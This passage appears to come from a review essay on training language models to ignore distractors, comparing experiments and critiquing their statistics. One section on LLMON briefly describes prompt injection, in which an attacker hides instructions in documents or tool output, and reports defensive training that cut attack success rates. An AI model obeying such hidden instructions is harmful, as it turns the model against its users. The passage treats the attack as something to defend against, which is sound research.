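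Yang and colleagues first tested existing models, with five exemplars in the prompt. As the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy on five-step problems fell from 43 to 19 percent, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. They describe the error rate as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok on these problems. That exponent would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors, but Grok's error rate rose only by a factor of 1.4, from 57 to 81 percent.

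### Training a small model with and without distractors

Yang and colleagues trained copies of LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open Meta model with one billion parameters, on 30,000 problems each, repeated fifty times. The training problems took 2 to 15 steps to solve, so test problems of 16 to 22 steps were out of distribution.

Each training set was clean, had distractors at one level (light, medium or hard), or mixed all three levels. The levels reflect the number of distractors, not how closely they resemble the question. A two-step problem has up to two distractors at the light level, three or four at medium and at least five at hard. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

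| Training problems | Clean, 2–15 steps | Distracted, 2–15 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps | Distracted, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light distractors | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium distractors | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| All three levels | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

On problems of familiar length, distractors lower the model's accuracy by 46 points after clean training but by only 4 points after training with hard distractors. Training with hard distractors therefore eliminates 91 percent of the drop, without reducing accuracy on clean problems.

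On problems with distractors, most of the errors made by the model trained without distractors were in choosing what to calculate. Its path accuracy was 41.3 percent, meaning that in well over half the problems it left out something necessary or included something unnecessary. It also made arithmetic mistakes in about one in eight of the solutions that followed the right path. After training on all three levels of distractor, that rate fell to about one in fifty. Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors interfere with calculation as well as with the choice of what to calculate.

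Training on light or medium distractors made the model less distractible but, puzzlingly, lowered its clean accuracy by more than 12 points. Yang and colleagues take the better results from hard distractors as evidence that difficulty drives the improvement. But the light set contains very few distractors, with none in problems of 11 or more steps and at most one in those of 4 to 10 steps. Training on a set so close to the clean one should have given similar clean accuracy. The drop may instead reflect chance differences between training runs, or some other difference in how the program selected the problems. Repeating each run a few times would help distinguish these explanations.

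The model did poorly on longer problems whichever training set was used. The copy trained on clean problems solved only 17.1 percent of them even without distractors, so length was the main obstacle. On 16-step problems with distractors, training on all three levels gave a step accuracy of 33.3 percent, compared with 22.0 percent after clean training. From 17 steps on, the two copies were about equal, and at 22 steps both solved about 6 percent.

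### Scoring each step of a solution

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the trained models with a search that relies on a process reward model, a second model that scores unfinished solutions. To train it, they collected solutions to 6,000 problems and had a program find the first mistake in each solution, which could be an arithmetic error or the use of an irrelevant quantity. They labeled everything before the mistake as good, and the mistake and everything after it as bad.

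The search generates several candidates for the next piece of the solution, scores them and keeps the best ones. For example, it might keep two of four candidates and continue each in two ways, which gives four new candidates. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, then returns the highest-scoring one.

The search raised the best model's accuracy on long distracted problems from 18.6 to 24.2 percent, but on problems of familiar length the gain was only 1.5 points. It did almost nothing for the clean-trained model, which went from 35.9 to 36.4 percent. Perhaps that model seldom generated the right step, or the scorer, which was trained to recognise irrelevant steps, wasn't good enough to pick it out. In Shi and colleagues' voting experiments, by contrast, the samples nearly always included a correct solution, and the difficulty was choosing it. The search also generates several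 times as much text as a single solution, and Yang and colleagues do not compare it with a vote over the same number of samples.

### What a small model and templated text can show

The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because the copies started from the same model and trained on the same number of problems, and changing the distractors made a very large difference. Training on clean data can evidently make a model distractible, at least on problems from this generator.

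But the training and test problems share the same templates. Every sentence has the form "The number of each X's Y equals", so a model can start from the name in the question and trace back the names it depends on, without any knowledge of supermarkets. The problem about Lucy's bank balance, by contrast, requires understanding that her mother's rent doesn't come out of Lucy's account. Yang and colleagues did not test their trained models on GSM-IC or other problems in more natural language, so it is unclear how much of the skill would transfer. A one-billion-parameter model trained fifty times on the same 30,000 problems is also highly specialised. A large general model may benefit less from such training and lose more of its other abilities.

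Training with distractors helped much less in a test on a larger model. *Reasoning Shift* describes further training of Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, an open reasoning model with seven billion parameters. Some training problems were unchanged, and others followed a passage of Shakespeare or one or more unrelated exchanges with a user. On MATH-500, accuracy after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare rose from 91.4 to 93.8 percent, but accuracy without added text also rose, from 94.5 to 96.1 percent, so the gap shrank only from 3.1 to 2.3 points. With unrelated exchanges of the same length, the gap grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points.

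The training did stop irrelevant text from shortening the model's reasoning. Before training, adding Shakespeare text to the problems cut the reasoning from about 2,700 tokens to about 1,900. After training, the reasoning was about 2,800 tokens with or without the added text, but the model was still less accurate with it than on clean problems.

Training on distractors therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. Lee and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning failed on their benchmark, NoisyBench. Training on distractors may not be necessary either. *DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) describes graph-writing models that became robust without it.

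### Word problems in ordinary language

In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on more natural problems. Their dataset, PROBLEMATHIC, has simple problems that need one operation and complex ones that need more. They prompted a language model to add irrelevant numbers to the training problems, but wrote the distractors in the test problems by hand.

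In one training problem, a shop stocks 327 bags of cat food and 600 bags of dog food, and the problem also mentions the bags' weight. The question is how many more bags of dog food there are than cat food. The training solution first explains that the weight is irrelevant, then lists the two relevant numbers and calculates 600 − 327 = 273. GPT-4 wrote these explanations.

The training sets were small, with 1,313 simple and 613 complex problems. The table shows percent accuracy after training on clean problems and after training on problems with distractors.

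| Model and test problems | Distracted test, clean training | Distracted test, distractor training | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, distractor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, simple | 42.6 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B, simple | 36.1 | 50.8 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, simple | 62.3 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, complex | 22.0 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 28.7 |
| Mistral-7B, complex | 22.9 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 25.7 |
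| Llama-2-13B, complex | 19.3 | 29.4 | 20.4 | 28.7 |

Training with distractors raised distracted accuracy in five of the six rows, but it lowered clean accuracy in three. In the last row, both scores rose by similar amounts, so most of that gain was general improvement. Anantheswaran and colleagues report average gains of 8.2 points on simple distracted problems and 7.1 on complex ones. (The first figure seems to use the 13B model's score after training on clean and distracted problems together. With distracted problems alone, the average is also 7.1.)

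These numbers are imprecise. The published percentages for simple problems are consistent with test sets of 61 distracted and 80 clean problems, so each problem changes the score by more than a percentage point. The two sets also can't consist entirely of matching pairs, so part of the gap between their scores may come from differences in the underlying problems.

The explanations in the training solutions also make it unclear what caused the improvement. The model trained on problems with distractors, but it also learned to sort the numbers into relevant and irrelevant ones before calculating. A useful control would keep the distractors in the problems and remove the explanations of them from the solutions.

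Automatically generated distractors can also teach a model to ignore information that it needs. This happens when an added fact changes the answer but the training solution ignores it. Two of the researchers graded 310 of the altered problems and judged that, on average, 18 percent contained an added number that gave away part of the solution, and 6 percent contained an addition that made the original answer wrong. The team removed the very bad examples that the graders found, but the graders had seen only a tenth of the problems, so others probably remained.

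### Writing better distractors

In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that many existing distractors are too easy to spot. One problem from Anantheswaran and colleagues' GSM8K variant asks how many cats a pet shop has left, and mentions the humidity. A model could learn that humidity never matters, which would not help it with other distractors.

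The method uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to add a condition to a problem and then check it in four steps. The model looks at whether the condition has a numerical connection to the problem, makes the problem harder, and fits the story, and whether it has faults such as an obvious hint that it is irrelevant. If the condition fails a check, the model gets an explanation and tries again.

In one result, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and eats them all. The added condition says that a medium pizza has 12 slices. He still eats 2 × 16 + 2 × 8 = 48 slices, but the irrelevant number looks like the relevant ones. An example in the prompt is harder. Five friends share a restaurant bill, and the added condition is a $5 service fee on bills above $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but a solver has to add up the bill to find that out. A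 filter that removes irrelevant text before any calculation couldn't safely remove the fee.

On these problems, Llama-2-7B scored 40.2 percent, compared with 62.0 percent on the original GSM8K problems and 56.3 percent on the variant with humidity and similar distractors. The comparison needs some caution because Anantheswaran and colleagues measured only 38.5 percent on GSM8K for the much larger Llama-2-70B without exemplars, so the two evaluations must differ in some important way. The method also reuses the original answers without a human check, so some of the 21.8-point drop from the original problems could come from added conditions that changed the correct answer. In one rejected draft, Betty's grandparents gave her another $2 towards a wallet, which reduced the amount she still needed from $5 to $3. GPT-3.5-Turbo caught that error, but it may have missed others.

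Yang, Li and their colleagues did not train a model on their problems, so we don't yet know whether distractors like the medium pizza make better training data than humidity readings.

### Hard distractors in retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt with the question. Some of the matches are usually irrelevant. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading such passages are and used the most misleading ones for training.

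They give the model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is then

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 counts as hard, and one below 0.2 as weak. Adding a hard passage to a prompt that also contained the relevant passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points in seven models. For the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. A weak passage lowered it by one point. The same passages tended to distract different models.

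Amiraz and colleagues collected hard passages in several ways. They took a search engine's highest-ranked irrelevant results, which were more distracting than lower-ranked ones. They also searched for text close to the question but far from the answer by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's. Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passages, including some that deny a wrong answer and some that mention one with a disclaimer. In one, Claude wrote that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, although another passage in the prompt named the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

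They then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, and another used results reranked by a second model. A third, the hard set, gave half the questions one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half only distracting passages. The table gives accuracy in percent on four question sets. The training questions came from the first, Natural Questions (NQ).

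| Model and training passages | NQ | PopQA | TriviaQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no fine-tuning | 37.9 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, search results | 40.7 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reranked results | 39.7 | 39.1 | 64.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hard passages | 42.8 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | 40.3 | 39.3 | 73.5 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search results | 46.9 | 49.5 | 78.7 | 48.0 |
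| Llama-3.1-8B, reranked results | 47.0 | 51.2 | 79.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard passages | 49.4 | 50.4 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

The 3B model had the largest gain over ordinary search results, about 7.5 points on WebQA. The 8B model gained less, and on PopQA it did slightly better with reranked results. Unlike the GSM-DC experiment, this one shows that the training can transfer, since three of the four test sets contain questions from other sources.

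Most of the improvement came from questions for which no passage contained the answer. On these questions in NQ, the 8B model's accuracy was 32.0 percent after training with hard passages and 19.9 percent after training with reranked results. When a passage did contain the answer, accuracy was lower after training with hard passages (59.8 percent) than after training with reranked results (63.2 percent). The model had apparently learned to rely more on its own memory and less on the passages. That helps when the search fails, but it would hurt on questions about recent events or private documents, where only the passages can supply the answer.

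The difficulty of the passages also may not be responsible for the effect, because the hard set had more prompts with no relevant passage. Half of its prompts had none, while the published averages imply a share of only about 30 percent for ordinary and reranked results on NQ. Training on more such prompts might produce much of the same effect, even if the passages were easy to dismiss.

### Labelling the text during training

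In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) use distractors to teach a model to obey labels. LLMON is a notation from IBM that uses special tokens to divide the prompt into named blocks of instructions and data. Another block specifies which instruction to carry out and which data to use, and the model should ignore any other instruction, wherever it appears.

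To teach this, the team added one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to existing training examples, keeping the desired output the same. This produced 133,000 additional variants from 67,000 examples. A model that follows the labels can ignore the additions, while one that relies on position or commanding language will make mistakes that training corrects.

The main test was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads. The researchers compared LLMON models with conventionally trained versions of the same IBM Granite models. The success rate of attacks hidden in text fell from 96.3 to 0.02 percent for the 8B model, and the rate for attacks hidden in the output of software tools fell from 52.8 to 3.1 percent. In prompts with several instructions, distractors received about 6 to 12 percent of the attention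 in four later layers of a 3B model trained with LLMON, compared with 35 to 47 percent in the conventional version. The researchers treat these attention figures only as a correlation.

The training lowered the 8B model's average mathematics score from 84.1 to 79.6 percent, though the 3B model lost only about two points. The labels also make inputs 7 to 15 percent longer.

It is hard to say how much the distractor variants contributed, because they make up about 1 percent of the training text and the team also used 130,000 examples of prompt injection, then several rounds of reinforcement learning. LLMON also needs a person or program to decide in advance which block is relevant. A user who types a word problem with an unnecessary number would normally put all of it in one block, so the labels would not help find the distractor.

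### Training on shuffled premises

He, He and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to order in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*. Their order-centric augmentation adds rearranged copies of problems to the training set. The simpler of its two methods shuffles the premises at random and keeps the conclusion and the correct label.

The other way shuffles the steps of a written solution, which takes more care because some steps depend on others. GPT-4o-mini writes the solution and lists the earlier steps that each step uses. A program turns this list into a graph and produces only orders in which every step comes after the ones it needs. For example, if step 3 uses the results of steps 1 and 2, the first two can swap places but step 3 must stay last. On shuffled FOLIO problems, Llama-3-8B scored 76.9 percent after training on valid step orders but only 69.2 percent after training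 on random orders, which ignore these dependencies.

The team fine-tuned three models on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic datasets, one dataset at a time. The table shows the effect of adding one copy of each problem with its premises shuffled. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Training | Original order | Shuffled order | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
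| Llama-3-8B | None | 48.2 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original order | 62.9 | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | With shuffled copies | 70.7 | 69.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 40.3 | 38.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Original order | 54.9 | 52.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | With shuffled copies | 63.1 | 62.6 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 45.8 | 45.6 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original order | 44.2 | 44.5 | −0.2 |
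| Mistral-7B | With shuffled copies | 58.7 | 58.4 | 0.3 |

Training on the shuffled copies made all three models more accurate, but accuracy rose about as much on problems in their original order as on shuffled ones. On the RuleTaker dataset, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 68.7 to 80.2 percent on shuffled problems and from 70.7 to 81.7 percent on the originals. The gap shrank from 2.0 points to 1.6, which could easily be chance, and there was no gap before any fine-tuning. The recovery formula gives 575 percent, but nearly all of that is general improvement.

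These results support shuffling as a way to make better use of a small training set. They are weak evidence that it makes models robust to premise order, which was He and colleagues' goal, because only Llama-2-13B's average gap clearly narrowed. The test was also mild, since the datasets' original order may not be the order a proof uses. Chen and colleagues found much larger effects when they compared shuffled premises with true forward order.

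The general improvement seems real, as shuffled copies raised accuracy for every model on every dataset. The advantage remained when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't fully explain it. A shuffled copy may work like a new problem, making it harder for the model to memorise the wording. However, some of the largest gains came where accuracy had been very low. Ordinary fine-tuning had left Mistral-7B at 25.2 percent on LogicNLI, no better than guessing among the four possible labels.

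More shuffling did not always improve accuracy. With three or four shuffled copies of each RuleTaker problem, accuracy on the original problems was about 83 percent, but with five it fell to 77.7 percent. Shuffling both the premises and the solution steps gave lower accuracy than shuffling the steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons. He and colleagues think that two kinds of rearrangement at once are too hard to learn from. Some of the variation may also be noise, because when they limited the training copies to particular degrees of shuffling, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on RuleTaker ranged from 64.3 to 80.6 percent with no clear pattern.

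*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) offers a reason why training on shuffled copies might not close the gap. Fine-tuning minimises a loss, which for one problem in several orders is

loss = average over the orders of −log(probability of the correct answer)

The loss is computed separately for each order, and no term compares them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another. The average loss is 0.31, the same as if the probability were 0.73 in both. Training therefore doesn't favor the consistent model. The gap would disappear if the model became certain of the right answer in every order, but training on a thousand problems doesn't make it that certain.

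Similar averages can also hide a lot of inconsistency. Jiang and Zhai compared GPT-5-mini's answers to the same problems with and without distractors. The distractors turned 14.8 percent of the answers from right to wrong and 14.6 percent from wrong to right, so average accuracy hardly changed. The same could happen when premises are reordered, but because He and colleagues report only averages, their results can't show how often a model solves a problem in one order and fails it in another. Counting the problems that a model solves in both orders, before and after training, would be a more direct test.

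## Rewarding a model for finding the relevant text

The solutions used in supervised fine-tuning can show a model how to leave out a distractor, but they rarely show how to recover from a wrong start, because their writers usually didn't make one. Some researchers therefore think a model must itself practise on problems that contain distractors and be scored on how well it handles them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The simplest score is whether the final answer is right, but a model can reach a right answer by luck or from memory without separating the relevant text from the rest. Lee and colleagues propose directly scoring how well the model separates relevant from irrelevant text, and built a benchmark to compare this with other remedies.

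### Eleven datasets with added noise

NoisyBench, published in January 2026, draws on eleven existing datasets. Three contain questions about retrieved documents, three test reasoning, and three test alignment, for example whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In the other two, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline and must use software tools.

Each of the 2,766 problems has a clean version and three noisy ones. One noisy version puts 100 unrelated documents before the question, another puts 20 unrelated chats before it, and the third uses hard negatives, which are distractors that closely resemble the question. The document datasets already had hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them for the other datasets, and further prompts were used to check that they neither contained the answer nor changed it. In one airline problem, a customer wants a cheap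 flight from New York to Seattle, and the distractor is a rambling passage about frequent flyer status, a baggage promotion and upgrades the customer doesn't want. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, whereas those in GSM-IC are single sentences.

The table gives average scores in percent. The last two columns show how much hard negatives lowered the scores, first as Lee and colleagues calculate the drop and then using ordinary averages.

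| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Drop (%) | Drop, ordinary averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44 | 36 |
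| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81 | 45 |

The two drops differ because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The lowest score affects this average the most. Their reported drop of up to 80 percent comes from the small DeepSeek model in the last row, whose score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which makes up 72 percent of the sum for all eleven datasets. With ordinary averages, the model's score still falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45 percent.

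The losses also vary widely across datasets. Hard negatives cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 percent on MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent on the 2025 AIME. On most datasets, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts (eight by default) is right, so the scores may understate the harm to a single attempt.

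Lee and colleagues argue that even random distractors can damage alignment. Some of their results support this. For example, random chats lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7 percent on questions that test for a survival instinct. But the examples they cite used hard negatives, which lowered scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 percent on BBQ.

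The BBQ results with hard negatives are also difficult to interpret, because the correct answer is often that the problem doesn't give enough information. One question asks which of two parents strictly obeys their husband. In the failed example that Lee and colleagues print, the model based its answer on an added story in which one of the parents accepts her husband's view. A careful human reader might do the same, so some of these distractors may have changed the correct answer despite the checks.

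In further tests, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the distractors became more similar to the question. Mixtures of different kinds of distractors did more damage than any single kind, even though Lee and colleagues kept the total length the same, so length doesn't explain the harm. Larger Qwen3 models were generally more robust, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters hardly differed. Tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores without distractors but lowered scores with them.

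### Building a training set and a reward

To test training as a remedy, Lee and colleagues created a dataset called NoisyInstruct. Every example has a question and an answer, and some also have a distractor, a hint, or both. A hint is an encyclopedia-style passage, written by a language model, that helps with the question without giving the answer. Hints can be very helpful. For a question about two lines that touch a parabola, the hint explains which equation to set up and how to get the requested sum without solving the equation.

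Their rationale-aware reward uses these hints as the reference for what the model should have found:

1. The model gets a question with a hint and possibly a distractor, and writes several solutions. In this experiment it wrote three.
2. In each solution, the model copies or paraphrases the text it considers helpful and puts it between tags that mark it as a reference.
3. A judge model compares the marked text with the hint and awards 1 if the model found the right information and 0 if it didn't.
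4. The training program adds this to the reward for a correct final answer.
5. Training raises the probability of solutions that scored above the average for their question and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

The last step uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. How strongly it changes the probability of a solution depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

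Suppose one solution marks the hint and answers correctly, another marks a distractor but still answers correctly, and a third marks a distractor and answers incorrectly. With the answer reward alone, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Training encourages both correct solutions equally, including the one that relied on a distractor. Adding an equally weighted reference reward makes the totals 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then encourages only the solution that used the right text. The extra reward also helps when all three answers are wrong, because they all get the same answer reward.

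### What each remedy gained

Lee and colleagues compared both versions of reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning on NoisyInstruct and to a prompt designed for finding information in large collections of text. The table gives average scores with hard negatives.

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Supervised | Answer reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
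| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For Qwen3-4B, the reward for correct answers produced most of the improvement, and the reference reward added about two points. The largest model gained less than three points in total. Using both rewards gave a higher average than the answer reward alone for all three models and all three kinds of distractor, though sometimes by less than a point. During training, the reference reward also reduced the share of solutions in which distractors misled the model.

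Lee and colleagues also tried three methods of context engineering, in which a model improves the text given to another model. GEPA revises the prompt after looking at failures, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps notes from earlier problems, and Agentic Context Engineering builds up a playbook of advice. None noticeably improved robustness. They report that these methods removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. They did not test System 2 Attention, so the results don't show that filtering in general fails.

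The averages here are also harmonic means, and one of them is wrong. With random documents, the published average for Qwen3-4B rises from 35.7 without training to 55.5 after training with both rewards, a reported improvement of 55 percent. But the eleven scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, so the improvement is 25 percent.

The harmonic mean can reverse a result. With random documents, supervised fine-tuning lowered the small DeepSeek model's harmonic mean from 11.6 to 8.9, mainly because its shop score fell from 1.7 to 1.1, but its ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3. Fine-tuning clearly harmed the Qwen models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities. That would also lower clean accuracy, so the failure is weak evidence against training on distractors in general. Training examples were also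 limited to 8,192 tokens, which is shorter than most of the distractors in the test.

A more serious problem is that the untrained models scored differently in the two experiments. Qwen3-4B solved 59.3 percent of the AIME problems with hard negatives in the benchmark test but only 14.4 percent in the comparison of remedies. Its overall averages in the benchmark test were 45.2 with random documents, 46.5 with random chats and 32.7 with hard negatives. After training with both rewards, its averages were 44.6, 40.8 and 33.4. The settings or model versions must have differed, so the gains from training are meaningful only relative to the weaker baseline and might be smaller under the benchmark test's conditions.

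The benefit seems to extend beyond the distractors used in training, which came from different sources than NoisyBench's and had little similarity to them. Accuracy on inputs without distractors also rose, perhaps because NoisyInstruct includes such examples, so part of the gain comes from general improvement.

### Preference training on distractions found by search

The rationale-aware reward requires a reference passage for every training question, whereas preference training needs only a right and a wrong answer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, used preference training against distractions that a search had found especially effective.

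The search starts from a multiple-choice question. A language model adds a story or other context designed to make one of the wrong options tempting, and writes one such version for each wrong option. The model under test then answers every version several times. The search continues from the version with the highest value:

value = exp(2 ÷ success rate) ÷ depth

Depth is the number of levels of additions so far. A version at depth 1 that the model solves half the time has a value of 54.6, while one it always solves has a value of 7.4, so the search builds on versions that already cause mistakes. The search saves any version the model fails every time. Separate checks discard versions that change the question's meaning or are too long.

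Seven models averaged 84.3 percent accuracy on a sample of original questions, 77.4 percent with distractions written in a single attempt, and 32.3 percent with distractions found by the search. The last figure is close to a worst case, because the search keeps only versions that a model has already answered incorrectly. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary text would cause errors.

Telling the seven models to focus on the essential part of the question changed each model's accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Huang and colleagues then tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They divided about 1,200 examples into training and test sets. Each example had a distracted question, a correct answer and a wrong one. Accuracy on distracted questions rose from 25.7 to 43.2 percent for Gemma-2-2B, from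 21.2 to 44.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.5 to 68.0 percent for Phi-3.5-mini. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 56.8 percent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore distractions but did not learn new facts. As evidence, they report that 82.1 percent of the answers Phi-3.5-mini originally got wrong were still wrong after training. This must refer to questions without distractions, because the model's accuracy on questions with distractions improved too much for the figure to apply to them. The figure suggests that the training added little knowledge.

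The gains could also come from the model learning to avoid whichever option the added text seems to support, since every distraction in the search favours a particular wrong option. That wouldn't help against a distractor that favours no option, and it would do harm when the context contains real evidence for the right one. The results can't rule out this explanation because the training and test questions came from the same search.

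Distractions may also work best on the model that wrote them. GPT-4o-mini scored 18.5 percent on questions altered with its own distractions and 23.5 percent with those from the stronger GPT-4o. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model could write good distractions for its own training.

### Distractors that change as the model learns

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, developed this idea into a full training method. A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful as a model learns to resist it, so they have the model write new ones throughout training. The same network plays both roles, with a different prompt for each:

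1. The model solves a mathematics problem eight times without any distractor.
2. Prompted to act as an adversary, it writes two hints that sound plausible but lead towards a wrong answer.
3. It solves the problem eight more times with each hint.
4. A program checks the answers. Training rewards correct solutions, both with and without a hint, and rewards each hint for the accuracy it costs.

The reward for a hint is

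clean success rate − success rate with the hint

If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without the hint but only three of eight with it, the reward for the hint is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If it solves the problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, the reward can't exceed 0.125. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from problems that the model can usually solve, where the hint is more likely to have caused a failure. A hint that helps the model gets a negative reward.

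The hints are often half right. One problem asks how many positive integers below 1,000 keep their value when you read their digits in a base one higher than the largest digit. The hint suggests that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 work. The correct answer is 279, which counts every number that has a single digit or contains a 9. In one solution, the model rejected the hint and got this right. Zhang and colleagues also print a wrong solution that ended at 271, and they blame the hint. But the model rejected the hint in that solution too, then left out the numbers from 1 to 8, so the hint may not have caused the error.

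Most of the tests measure clean accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues wanted distractors to make the model better at mathematics in general. Using the same training budget for both, they compared the method with DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers to ordinary problems. The method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 58.0 percent, while DAPO raised it to 52.1 percent. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method raised average accuracy from 56.7 to 63.9 percent, while DAPO raised it to 60.1 percent.

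Fixed hints, written before training, also gave better results than DAPO but improved them less than evolving hints did, even when Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, wrote them. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often the hints in a training step lowered accuracy by more than five points. Gemini's hints did so in 3.9 percent of steps in the first half of training and 1.0 percent in the second, while evolving hints did so in 18.4 percent and then 20.4 percent. The Qwen model's own fixed hints started at 8.7 percent, so they also lowered its accuracy by this much more often than Gemini's did.

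The evidence is more mixed for robustness to unseen distractors. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write distractors for GSMIR problems and for multiple-choice questions from MMLU and OpenBookQA, two general knowledge benchmarks. The multiple-choice tests follow *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the later published version of *Breaking Focus*. The table shows how much the distractors reduced accuracy, so lower is better.

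| Model | GSMIR | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.96 | 9.39 | 19.03 |
| Qwen3-4B after *Seirênes* | 3.05 | 4.91 | 16.21 |

Training on misleading mathematical hints nearly halved the loss on MMLU, which covers many other subjects. This is good evidence of transfer, because a rule for avoiding one kind of mathematical trap would hardly explain it. The loss on OpenBookQA fell only a little, and the loss on GSMIR, already small, did not fall. The comparison also omits the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO), which might have become more robust too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hints.

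The adversary's hints can also mislead much stronger models. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 39.6 to 35.7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4 to 73.2 percent.

The method takes a lot of computation to train, since each problem requires 24 solutions and two hints instead of eight solutions. The program therefore sets aside problems that the model solves in every attempt, with and without hints. By the end of training, this had removed about half the problems and saved an estimated third of the computation. Using the time for more clean practice seems to help less. When both methods ran for 40 hours on the same hardware, *Seirênes* did better on the 2025 AIME than DAPO did with 24 clean solutions per problem.

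### Writing the solution as a graph

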